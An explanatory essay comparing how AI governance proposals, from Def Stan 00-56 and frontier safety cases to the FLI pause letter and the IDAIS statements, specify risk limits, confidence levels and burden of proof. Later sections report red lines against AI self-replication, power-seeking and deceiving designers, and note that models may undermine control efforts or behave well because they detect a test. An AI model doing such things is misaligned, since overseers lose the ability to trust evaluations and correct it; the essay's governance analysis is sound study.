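# How AI governance proposals word their demands for safety evidence in proportion to risk

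## What a demand for proportionate safety evidence has to specify

Proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often allow developers to build or release a system only with evidence that it is safe. Many also require more evidence for systems that could do more harm. The proposals mostly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time. Laws often define these models by the computing power used to train them. Phrases such as "high confidence" and "commensurate with risk" appear in scientists' letters, guidance from government institutes, company policies, European rules and American bills.

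A proportionality clause ties the amount or quality of evidence to the size of the possible harm. Such clauses predate concern about AI, and one of the plainest comes from military procurement. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, known as Def Stan 00-56, binds contractors who build or supply military systems whenever a contract invokes it. Clause 11.3.1 of Part 1 (Issue 4, 1 June 2007) reads in part: "The quantity and quality of the evidence shall be commensurate with the potential risk". The same sentence also ties the evidence to the complexity of the system and "the unfamiliarity of the circumstances involved". "Potential risk" here means the risk the system would pose with no safeguards, so a contractor cannot use good safeguards to justify thin evidence.

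The clause requires more evidence for greater risk, but it does not specify a baseline amount or how much to add as risk rises. Suppose two contractors write control software for the same missile. One submits six months of test results. The other submits the same results, a mathematical analysis of the code and a review by an outside firm. Both can claim to have complied. The clause also does not specify how much risk may remain once the evidence is in, or whose opinion of the evidence counts. If a law on frontier models contained only this sentence, a developer, a regulator and a court could reach three different answers about the same model.

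### The limit and the proof

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model to the public, and someone might use it to cause a mass-casualty event within a year. A rule might allow the release if there is "at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty event". This is a risk limit, the largest probability or amount of harm the rule allows. The rule might also require the developer to have "shown with 95% confidence" that the risk is no higher. This is a standard of evidence, which sets how sure someone must be that the risk stays within the limit. Legislators could tighten either one separately, by cutting the limit to 1 in 100,000 or by raising the confidence to 99%.

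The difference matters because people can only estimate the true chance of a rare disaster, and their estimate may be wrong. Loosely, 95% confidence leaves a 5% chance that the developer's analysis is mistaken, though statisticians often use the phrase more narrowly, for how often a method of estimation succeeds. If the risk is exactly 1 in 10,000 when the analysis is right and 1 in 100 when it is wrong, the overall chance of disaster is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.000595, or about 1 in 1,700. Most of that, 0.0005, comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

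| Risk limit | Confidence | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | about 1 in 1,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 95% | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | about 1 in 5,000 |

On these invented figures a limit ten times stricter hardly helps, while four extra points of confidence cut the danger by two thirds. The exact numbers depend on how bad things would be if the analysis were wrong, but the pattern holds wherever a mistaken analysis could hide a much larger risk. A text that calls only for "high confidence of safety" leaves the limit blank. One that sets a limit and omits the confidence may have left out the part that does most of the work. (Whether anyone could run enough tests to support such figures is a separate problem.)

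Now suppose the developer's evidence supports only 80% confidence. Whether the release goes ahead depends on the burden of proof, meaning which party loses if the evidence falls short. If the developer bears it, the developer has to delay the release, but if the authority has to show that the model breaches the limit before stepping in, the release may go ahead on the same evidence. The outcome also depends on the decision-maker, the person or body that judges whether the evidence is sufficient. A company's board and a regulator can honestly disagree about the same evidence, and the board has a financial interest in the answer. A rule may also involve an independent evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer that tests the model or reviews the developer's evidence, without giving that evaluator any say in the decision.

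The demand for evidence is supposed to rise as models become more capable, so it also has to specify when it rises and what changes. A common trigger is a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which stricter duties begin, such as being able to give real help in making a biological weapon. Crossing it could bring a lower risk limit, a higher standard of evidence, an outside reviewer, or a shift in the burden of proof from the authority to the developer. "More evidence" need not mean any of these, since a developer could run ten times as many tests of the same kind and leave the decision-maker no surer than before.

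### The safety case

Engineers usually set out such evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to frontier models. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The paper divides a safety case into four parts and illustrates them with a sketch for an imaginary model.

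The objectives state what has to be true for the system to count as safe enough. They concern outcomes, so "we tested the model with the best available techniques" would not qualify. The sketch defines unacceptable risk as a chance of at least 1 in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The arguments are a hierarchy of claims that together imply that the system meets the objectives. In the sketch, the developer argues that the model is unable to cause serious harm because it crosses none of the "red lines" of dangerous ability that experts have named. The evidence supports the claims and includes test reports, the record of the expert consultation, and findings from outside red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses.

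The scope gives the conditions under which the argument holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free account can use the model online, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope also has a buffer for gains in ability after release, including a year of expected improvement in prompting and in the software that people build around the model. Once progress uses up the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

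The risk limit therefore belongs in the objectives, and confidence belongs in the arguments, where the developer explains how sure it is of each claim and of the conclusion. The objectives in the sketch give a number for the limit but not for confidence. For the burden of proof, Buhl and colleagues assume that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is not. They also separate three roles. The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as the board or a regulator acts on it, though a regulator may both review and decide. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case like it would be good enough for a real model. The format guarantees little by itself, because a document with all four parts would still be a safety case even if the company set a generous limit and had only modest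 confidence.

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and offshore oil and gas followed after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators also moved from detailed rules to goals. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) gives the example of a cliff, where a detailed rule requires a rail one metre high at the edge, whereas a goal requires only that people do not fall off. An inspector can measure a rail, but with a goal somebody has to judge whether the fence, the warden or the net is enough, which raises the question of how much evidence to require.

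Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics find little robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a form of regulation, and that safety cases can decay into paperwork, a danger highlighted by the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that frontier AI researchers have borrowed the name and dropped much of the practice. In established industries, engineers build the case from the start of design until the system is retired, whereas the AI versions mostly justify a finished model at release on the ground that tests found nothing wrong. The paper points out that aircraft are safe because of decisions that engineers took throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This criticism is fair to much of the AI work but a little hard on Buhl and colleagues, who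 briefly mention cases that begin before development. It matters for the standard of evidence because a clean set of final tests supports less confidence than the same tests combined with a documented design history.

### What Def Stan 00-56 leaves to judgement

British safety regulation used the word "commensurate" before 2007. Penny and colleagues describe draft rules for air traffic software, written for the UK's Civil Aviation Authority, under which the regulator needs evidence "commensurate with the software risks". The December 2004 edition of the Ministry of Defence's safety standard required a contractor's safety effort and the detail of its analysis to be commensurate with the system's potential risk and complexity. By 2007 that clause also named unfamiliar circumstances, and the ministry applied all three criteria to the effort, the argument in the safety case and the evidence.

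Under the Ministry of Defence's non-binding guidance to the 2007 edition, the depth of a safety case should depend on uncertainty as well as risk. A ship's stability certificate addresses a known problem by known means, so it does not need deep analysis. When both the problem and the solution are unfamiliar, the contractor should provide a much more detailed argument and deeper evidence. A frontier model with new abilities, open to the public for almost any purpose, would fall into that group on any reasonable reading.

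Under a further clause, when a contractor relies on a safeguard to reduce a risk, the evidence for the safeguard must match the size of the reduction. By that logic, an AI developer who claims a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 dangerous requests needs far more evidence than one who claims it stops half. An estimate of the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is only as well supported as the evidence that the safeguards work.

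The Ministry of Defence states its risk limit as a principle and gives no number. Contractors must make every risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the money and military capability lost by going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The remaining risk must also be tolerable or "broadly acceptable". Unless the contract provides otherwise, the contractor drafts the criteria for both terms and agrees them with the Duty Holder, the ministry official responsible for the system's safety. Even an "unacceptable" risk may remain in exceptional circumstances.

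The standard of evidence is just as unspecified. The evidence must be "compelling", objective where possible, and diverse enough that an error in one piece does not invalidate the whole argument. No clause states how much proof a given level of risk requires, or how to weigh complexity against unfamiliarity. The contractor and the Duty Holder accept the risk when they agree that the evidence is sufficient. If they cannot agree, they negotiate before an independent arbiter whom both accept. The ministry alone decides whether to have an independent safety auditor. According to the guidance, the "ultimate test of sufficiency of effort and adequacy of evidence" is whether the safety case gains acceptance. This definition is circular, but the procedure can work because the Duty Holder represents the customer and can withhold agreement. An AI company that reviews its own safety case has no equivalent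 of the Duty Holder.

Engineers have tried to replace some of this judgement with a scale. The air traffic rules that Penny and colleagues describe had five "assurance evidence levels". The operator set the level for each software function, mainly according to how dangerous the function was, and the regulator had to accept it. At the higher levels, the operator also had to supply a second, independent argument, since evidence from a single source may "run out of steam". The drafters believed that the demand should also rise with novel solutions, complicated requirements and long chains of contractors, but they admit that they found no acceptable way to put this into the published document.

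Hawkins and Kelly (2012), in *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance*, separate two arguments that the wording of the 2007 edition of Def Stan 00-56 combines. A "risk argument" shows how the supplier controls the dangers to which its software could contribute. A "confidence argument" shows why anyone should believe the risk argument. The principles behind the risk argument are the same for all software, but the confidence required has four levels. At the lowest level, the remaining uncertainty could lead to a breach of a safety requirement, though not in normal operation. At the second, a breach would occur only in exceptional circumstances. At the third, the supplier has taken every reasonably practicable step and a breach is unlikely. At the highest, Hawkins and Kelly require "absolute assurance", with no uncertainty left.

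No testing programme can deliver that, because each kind of evidence has weaknesses, which they list themselves. Tests may miss some outputs, formal analysis depends on the accuracy of its assumptions, and reviews are subjective. The scale is usable in the middle but fails at the top, where a rule about catastrophic harm from AI would need it.

The Ministry of Defence's October 2023 edition keeps the definition of a safety case almost word for word. Its clauses on safety cases no longer contain the sentence about the quantity and quality of evidence, and require arguments and evidence that are "sound, comprehensive and trustworthy". The edition is firmer about who decides whether a risk is acceptable. Only an "accountable person", whom the ministry nominates for each system, may judge that a risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. Contractors must also do engineering work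 that could uncover evidence against their own safety case.

A reader who wants to know what any text on AI safety evidence commits people to can put four questions to it:

1. What limit does it place on the risk?
2. How sure must the decision-maker be that the risk is within that limit?
3. Who has to show it, and who judges?
4. How does the demand tighten as models become more capable?

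## The 2023 open letter calling for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contained an early and widely read demand for proportionate evidence about AI. The institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, dated the letter 22 March 2023. By August 2026 it had 31,810 signatories, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign.

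In March 2023, the letter's signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that month. Labs and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. If the labs did not quickly agree to pause, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also wanted the pause to be "verifiable", but Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify it.

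### A sliding standard and a fixed one

According to the letter, developers should build powerful AI systems only when "we are confident" that the effects will be good and the risks manageable. The letter requires this confidence to be "well justified", and to be higher for systems that could have larger effects.

The letter scales the confidence required, rather than the amount of evidence as in the Ministry of Defence's clause, and confidence is closer to what a decision-maker needs. The words "well justified" rule out confidence that rests only on optimism. The demand applies to developing a system, when there is no finished model to test, so much of the evidence would have to come from smaller models, the design and the developer's procedures.

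In the letter, the required confidence depends only on the magnitude of a system's potential effects. Explaining why he signed, Bengio wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that people should weigh risks by both their size and their estimated probability. Leaving probability out has one advantage, because it is often easier to see how bad a misuse could be than to estimate how likely it is. But almost any general-purpose model could conceivably have enormous effects, so if a bare possibility counts, every frontier model belongs at the top of the scale. "Effects" also includes good ones, so on a literal reading the letter requires more confidence in a model that might cure many diseases than in one that might cure a few.

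The letter's other standard does not vary with risk. The shared protocols should ensure that systems following them are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", wording that matches the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. A footnote claims "ample legal precedent" and cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, under which AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk".

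The OECD's principles do not fit as a precedent because they are not binding law, and because "unreasonable safety risk" is a limit on risk, whereas reasonable doubt is a standard of evidence. A developer might prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a model carries a 1% yearly chance of disaster, and most people would still call that risk unreasonable.

The two standards could be reconciled by applying reasonable doubt only to the most powerful systems and lower standards to weaker ones. The text gives this some support, since the protocols are for "advanced" AI and the pause covers only systems more powerful than GPT-4. But reasonable doubt may be too weak a standard for the most powerful systems. Courts rarely put a number on it, but suppose it means 99% confidence, and suppose an unsafe model would have a 1 in 10 chance of causing a mass-casualty event within a year. The chance of disaster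 from a model that passes could then be as high as 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case was 1 in 10 million, which is 10,000 times stricter.

A more sensible reading treats reasonable doubt as the minimum standard for every system more powerful than GPT-4, with the required confidence rising from there. This is consistent with both sentences, but it is demanding, because even a model slightly stronger than GPT-4 would have to meet the criminal standard. A lawyer might instead argue that what counts as "reasonable" depends on the stakes, since a doubt that is trivial for a recipe assistant is serious for a model that can design viruses. In that case, the seemingly fixed standard would also vary with the stakes. The institute did not indicate which reading it intended.

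### Who judges, and when the pause could end

The letter says that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilisation "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", but it is less firm about who should make them. Independent outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols, which the labs would help to write. An auditor could confirm that a lab followed a protocol without judging whether the model is safe. The outside experts are also unelected, so their advantage over company leaders has to be their independence. The signatories also wanted new regulatory authorities but did not assign them the final decision, and they did not identify the "we" who must be confident.

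The letter puts the burden of proof on the developer, and some readers thought it too heavy. In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) described the requirement as not far from a de facto ban. The letter covers risks from propaganda and lost jobs to human extinction, and he doubted that developers could show in advance that any new technology with wide social effects would do more good than harm. He would have required them to be "certain" that a new system can be contained and poses no existential risk. His test covers fewer risks but demands stronger evidence, although certainty is as unattainable here as it is at the top of Hawkins and Kelly's scale.

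In *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, asked the signatories why they had chosen six months, when anyone would know it was safe to resume, and why the same caution would not apply forever. He found one consistent answer in the position of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who wanted a complete shutdown. On his view, scaling is safe when people understand AI systems well enough to explain mathematically why they will do nothing bad. Few people expect to reach that standard soon, but it does describe the evidence that would end the pause.

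The institute replied to critics on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some had complained that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute answered that the computing power used in training was a good proxy, so a pause could apply above some threshold, but it did not propose a number. It conceded that the necessary reforms would take longer than six months, and hoped that companies would use the pause to coordinate. It argued that rivals abroad could not catch up in six months. As a precedent, it cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted risky experiments agreed on rules for continuing.

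Other critics accused the institute of putting imagined catastrophes ahead of present harms such as racist and sexist bias, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute replied that both deserve work. This dispute also affects the sliding standard, because people who disagree about which effects count will also disagree about their magnitude. The letter and the institute's replies contain no risk limit, no required level of confidence, and no method for measuring confidence.

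### Effort and proof in the Asilomar Principles

The letter opens by quoting the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a set of 23 principles from a conference the institute held at Asilomar, California, in January of that year. Under Principle 20, which the letter quotes, people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources". The more specific Principle 21 requires that the risks of AI systems, especially catastrophic ones, be subject to "planning and mitigation efforts commensurate with their expected impact".

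Expected impact usually means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, and so does a 1 in 10 chance of killing 10,000. Principle 21 would require the same effort for both, but under the 2023 letter, which mentions only magnitude, the first would count as a hundred times larger. A practical weakness of the 2017 wording is that someone has to estimate the probability before knowing how much effort to make. A developer who starts with a low guess could do little work and never find out that the guess was wrong.

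Principle 21 of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles requires effort to increase with risk. A company that triples its safety staff in response to a larger risk has complied, even if nobody is any surer that its model is safe. Principle 6 covers proof separately, requiring AI systems to be safe throughout their working lives, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". That requirement does not increase with the danger and may even weaken, since verification is likely to be least feasible for the most capable systems. The 2023 letter's main advance on the 2017 principles was to require confidence to increase with the stakes.

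### Agreement among scientists as the test

On 22 October 2025 the institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, which had 134,015 signatures by August 2026. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The 2023 letter asked for confidence that rises with a system's effects, whereas the statement makes scientific agreement a condition for allowing one kind of system.

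Requiring a scientific consensus avoids having to calculate how much evidence is enough. Scientists can weigh tests, theory and experience together, and a single company would struggle to manufacture a consensus. But experts can agree about the risk without agreeing that the project is safe. If every expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, whether they agree that the project is safe depends on whether 5% is an acceptable risk, which the Statement leaves open. If 80% of experts say one in a million and 20% say one in ten, most people would call the 80% a broad majority, yet the average estimate is about 2%. The Statement does not specify who counts as a scientist or what share makes a consensus. The phrase "will be done" also requires a prediction about the builders' conduct, which computer scientists may be poorly placed to make.

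Public support is a separate condition, because people could withhold it from a system that every expert thought safe. It gives the public a say, which the 2023 letter's provision for outside experts did not clearly do. The institute released a poll at the same time. According to its announcement, reposted as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until there was scientific agreement that it was safe and controllable. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, summarised the same poll as opposition until superintelligence is "proven" safe, which is a harder test than scientific agreement.

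Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, also took the Statement to mean "until proven safe", and he objected to that condition most. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduced in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* (2025), Ball wrote that he would have kept quiet about a call never to build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the Statement, because he had assumed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

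Ball gave his reasons in a debate with Max Tegmark, the institute's president, which the host, Shapira, published as *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. He argued that a law would have to define superintelligence and would probably cover useful systems too. The Statement's preamble describes AI that outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the institute's announcement uses "most" instead. Ball also argued that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask manufacturers for specific positive claims about a plane's parts, not for proof that it will never crash.

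His most serious objection was that scientists cannot learn whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. If the prohibition stops them, they cannot gather the evidence for a consensus, and if it exempts an approved group, that group gains a dangerous monopoly. The objection is strong against a ban that covers experiments close to superintelligence. It is weaker where scientists can learn from less capable systems, which the Statement does not prohibit, though those results may not carry over to superintelligence.

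Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Under his proposal, companies would have to show independent experts, with numbers, that specified harms were small enough, as drug makers do. He said that before a company can start building a nuclear reactor, for example, it must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. Ball observed that this was a licensing system and no longer a ban. Tegmark's proposal also brings back the risk limit and quantified evidence that the Statement had replaced with consensus, but the Statement gives no figure comparable to the one for reactors.

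Signatories disagree about whether the Statement calls for a ban. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. Whether it amounts to a ban in practice depends on whether the consensus is ever reached. Mowshowitz, who signed, thinks that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe and that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He and other defenders say the Statement was meant to show how many people share a concern, with the details to follow.

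Some later proposals are more specific. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. It is easier to check whether a date has passed than whether a consensus exists, but a delay until a set date does not by itself require any evidence of safety.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) turns the Statement into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly less than many near-frontier models use. The conditions for lifting the restrictions might include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work on superintelligence,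 and strong controls on misuse. Until then, researchers would have to build that record on existing models and smaller new ones. A council of governments would run the agreement, so scientific consensus would inform the decision but not determine it. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable but do not give a figure they would accept.

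## The International Dialogues on AI Safety and the high-confidence safety case

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists write joint statements on the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, convened the first in October 2023. *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), from Yao's institute, Tsinghua IIIS, lists five dialogues so far, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The statements bind no government or company, but they show what scientists from the two leading AI powers could agree to demand. Some signatories work for developers that would have to meet the demands, including Zhipu AI in China and Anthropic in the United States.

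### From registration to red lines

The first group met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 31 October 2023. Its statement, IDAIS (2023), is mostly about getting information to governments. Anyone who creates, sells or uses a model above "a certain capability threshold" would have to register it, and outside auditors would examine frontier developers' information security and the safety of their models. Developers would also give the authorities their risk assessments and predictions of how their systems will behave in outside tests and after release. These predictions are useful evidence because a developer whose predictions are repeatedly wrong does not understand its own system, even if the test results are good.

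The signatories also wanted clear "red lines" and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, along with all its copies. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers would have to "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross the lines. So the developer bears the burden of proof from the first statement onwards, and the standard of evidence is whatever satisfies the regulator, much as in the Ministry of Defence's guidance. The Oxford group did not say what the red lines were.

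In March 2024 the scientists met in Beijing and supplied five. Under IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should:

- be able to replicate or upgrade itself unless people have expressly agreed and taken part;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
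- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross the other lines.

The red lines take the place of a risk limit, but they are absolute and include no probabilities. Most of them concern what a system can do. A developer can test for an ability, but failing to find it does not prove that it is absent. The red line on power concerns how a system behaves, which is harder to rule out because a system that never sought power in tests might still do so in an untested situation. The red line on deception matters for all the others, because tests that find no dangerous abilities in weapons or cyberattacks are very weak evidence if the system can reliably fool its testers.

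The Beijing signatories put the onus on developers to "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the red lines, such as through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". A proof is far stronger evidence than an evaluation, but the word "or" means a developer could provide only an evaluation and claim to have complied.

### How the Venice scheme would work

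IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from the Venice meeting of September 2024, says that testing gives only "a coarse-grained understanding of a model", which is not enough to guarantee that an advanced system is safe. It proposes a Safety Assurance Framework that each country would run for itself.

It begins with agreement on the red lines. Each line has an early-warning threshold set short of it, a level of ability "indicating that a model may cross or come close to crossing" the line. For the line on weapons, the threshold might be the ability to guide a biology student through several of the hardest steps in making a pathogen. Developers would test their models regularly for worrying abilities. Before deployment, independent auditors with access to each developer's staff, systems and records would check the developer's claims.

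A model below the thresholds needs "only limited testing and evaluation". If a model exceeds one, the developer must submit a high-confidence safety case showing that the system is safe. For "sufficiently advanced" systems, the case should also cover the company's organisation, including its incentives and who is accountable for what. States could require independent experts to approve the case before the developer trains the model further or deploys it.

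Monitoring continues after release, because systems that interact with users and with one another may create risks that nobody predicted. The signatories suggested automated checks on a model's behaviour, central databases of incidents, and reports on where critical systems depend on AI. Other software would check that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, and would safely shut the model down if someone ran it outside the conditions the case covers. This would automatically enforce what Buhl and colleagues call the scope of a safety case.

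The scheme is vaguest about how safety cases are approved. Developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines, but states only "could" require expert approval. In the organisers' press release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, domestic authorities require developers "to present" safety cases before deployment, subject to independent audits. Unless someone has the power to reject a weak case, a developer can meet that requirement just by submitting one.

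The demand also rises in a single step, apart from the extra material on company organisation. Suppose the threshold for cyberattacks is a score of 50 on some test. A model that scores 49 needs limited testing, while models that score 51 and 95 both need a full safety case, and the signatories did not ask for more confidence in the higher-scoring one. Under the 2023 pause letter, by contrast, the required confidence would keep rising with a system's potential effects. A single step is easier to administer because developers know before they start what evidence they must provide, and officials can check whether a model is above the threshold without working out how much more confidence to require for each extra point.

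But the step depends on the kind of evidence that the signatories distrusted. Testers use coarse-grained tests to identify which models need stronger evidence, so a model whose abilities they underestimate never reaches the safety-case stage. Placing the threshold well short of the red line leaves room for such mistakes. The margin needed depends on how badly the tests can err, and the Venice statement does not specify one.

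### Two definitions of a high-confidence safety case

The Venice statement defines a high-confidence safety case as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the system's design is safe. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels's essay in the magazine Noema, reprints the recommendations in full but has a different sentence here, in which the developer shows that the design "achieves a low probability of harm in a transparent, explainable manner".

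The two versions set different kinds of requirement. "Low probability of harm" is a vague risk limit that accepts some remaining risk. Convincing the scientific community is a standard of evidence, applied to the claim that the design is simply "safe". A developer who had to satisfy both would need to show that the risk was low and convince scientists that the estimate was right.

Both versions describe the requirement as common practice in other safety-critical engineering. This is fair for the demand to show a low probability of harm, which designers of aircraft and nuclear plants have to meet. It is less accurate for the demand to convince the scientific community. A British defence contractor, for example, has to convince the Duty Holder and perhaps an auditor, but scientists at large never see the safety case. AI developers would have similar reasons for secrecy, since a convincing case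 about biological weapons might contain details that nobody should publish. A regulator would then have to guess whether the scientific community would be convinced if it could read those details.

The Venice recommendations don't put numbers on "high" or "low", so two regulators could fairly claim to follow them while accepting very different risks. Suppose one country's regulator requires 90% confidence that the yearly risk of a mass-casualty event is at most 1 in 1,000, and another's requires 99.9% confidence that it is at most 1 in 10 million. If the yearly risk is 1 in 100 whenever the developer's analysis is wrong, the overall yearly chance of disaster from a model that only just passes is about 1 in 530 in the first country and 1 in 99,000 in the second.

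At Oxford and again in Beijing, the scientists did give a figure for safety spending, asking developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to it. That fraction is the only quantity in either statement. Gardels' version of the Venice text also sets a target of a third, for independent research funds, but the wording in the statement itself is "a significant fraction".

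### Who should choose the figure

In May 2024, between the Beijing and Venice meetings, *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Yao and colleagues. All four convenors of the dialogues were among its authors. The paper explains in more detail why developers should carry the burden of proof. Current tests can easily miss problems, and governments may not be able to develop the expertise to find them in time. Treating a powerful system as safe until someone proves otherwise would therefore let dangerous systems through. Developers know their systems best, so Bengio and colleagues would require them to show that their plans keep the risk within acceptable limits.

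Governments would choose those limits, employ experts and auditors to assess the safety cases, and hold developers liable for safety claims that later prove false. Bengio and colleagues thought that even people who doubt that AI will become very powerful could accept this arrangement, because it is easier to show that a less capable system is safe.

There are good reasons to leave the figure to governments. How much danger a society should accept in exchange for new medicines or faster growth is a political question, and computer scientists have no special standing to answer it. Regulators can also revise a number as measurement improves. A number written in Venice in 2024 would have been a guess, and later negotiators might have found it hard to abandon. Chinese and Western participants may also have found it easier to agree on "high confidence" than on 99%, although this is speculation.

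The drawback is most serious across borders. The Venice signatories wanted countries to recognise one another's frameworks, so that a safety case accepted in one could count in another. If the two imaginary regulators above did this, developers would take their models to the more lenient one, and the stricter country would face a risk nearly 190 times higher than it had chosen. The signatories also wanted the frameworks to be commensurable, and an international body might eventually set common standards, but those standards would need to include the missing numbers or at least a shared way of choosing them.

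### When nobody can meet the demand

The Venice signatories wrote that "we have not yet developed the necessary science" to control and safeguard advanced AI. If they were right, no developer could yet produce an analysis that would convince scientists that a very advanced system is safe. The requirement would then act as a ban, although it was presented as a condition for going ahead. Critics made much the same complaint about the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence.

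Russell accepts this consequence. thevergetoday's *Ai global red lines extreme risk united nations* reports that, at a briefing for a later campaign for global red lines, he said developers "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.) He compared them with nuclear power developers, who did not build plants until they had some idea of how to make the plants safe. On this view, the lack of an adequate safety case is a fact about the technology, and the industry's inability to meet the standard does not oblige the regulator to lower it.

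That answer is reasonable for AGI but less convincing for a model that has just passed an early-warning threshold, because such a model may be very useful and only moderately dangerous, and its developer could limit who uses it. The UK government's AI institute did not expect early safety cases to reach high confidence even for present systems. If they don't, a regulator must either block models it thinks are probably fine or accept weaker evidence than the wording requires.

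*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) raises a related difficulty. Safety cases often end in a yes-or-no claim, such as that deploying the system "does not pose unacceptable risk", but developers often cannot make such a claim with certainty. An honest developer would have to report a degree of confidence instead. If the law required only "high confidence", a regulator under commercial pressure could decide that 80% was high, and few people outside would notice. If the law gave a figure, changing it would require a public amendment. The prohibition objection is therefore also an argument for numbers, because a standard without one can come to be applied as a ban or as a formality while its wording stays the same.

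### Shanghai and London

The fourth dialogue took place in Shanghai in July 2025. According to the *Special Edition* newsletter from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation whose chief executive signed the dialogue's statement, the scientists called for safety assurance from frontier developers, verifiable global red lines for AI behaviour, and research into systems that are safe by design. The assurance would include rigorous evaluations, red-teaming, and monitoring before and after release. Concordia AI found that much of this repeated earlier statements, but that the scientists, who had previously placed most of the danger in the future, now wrote that some systems already show the "capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

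This means a developer needs more evidence, even if the formal standard stays the same. A good test result is weaker evidence of safety when the model may have behaved well because it detected the test. The developer then has to show how the model behaves when it detects no sign of being observed, or find evidence that does not depend on its behaviour.

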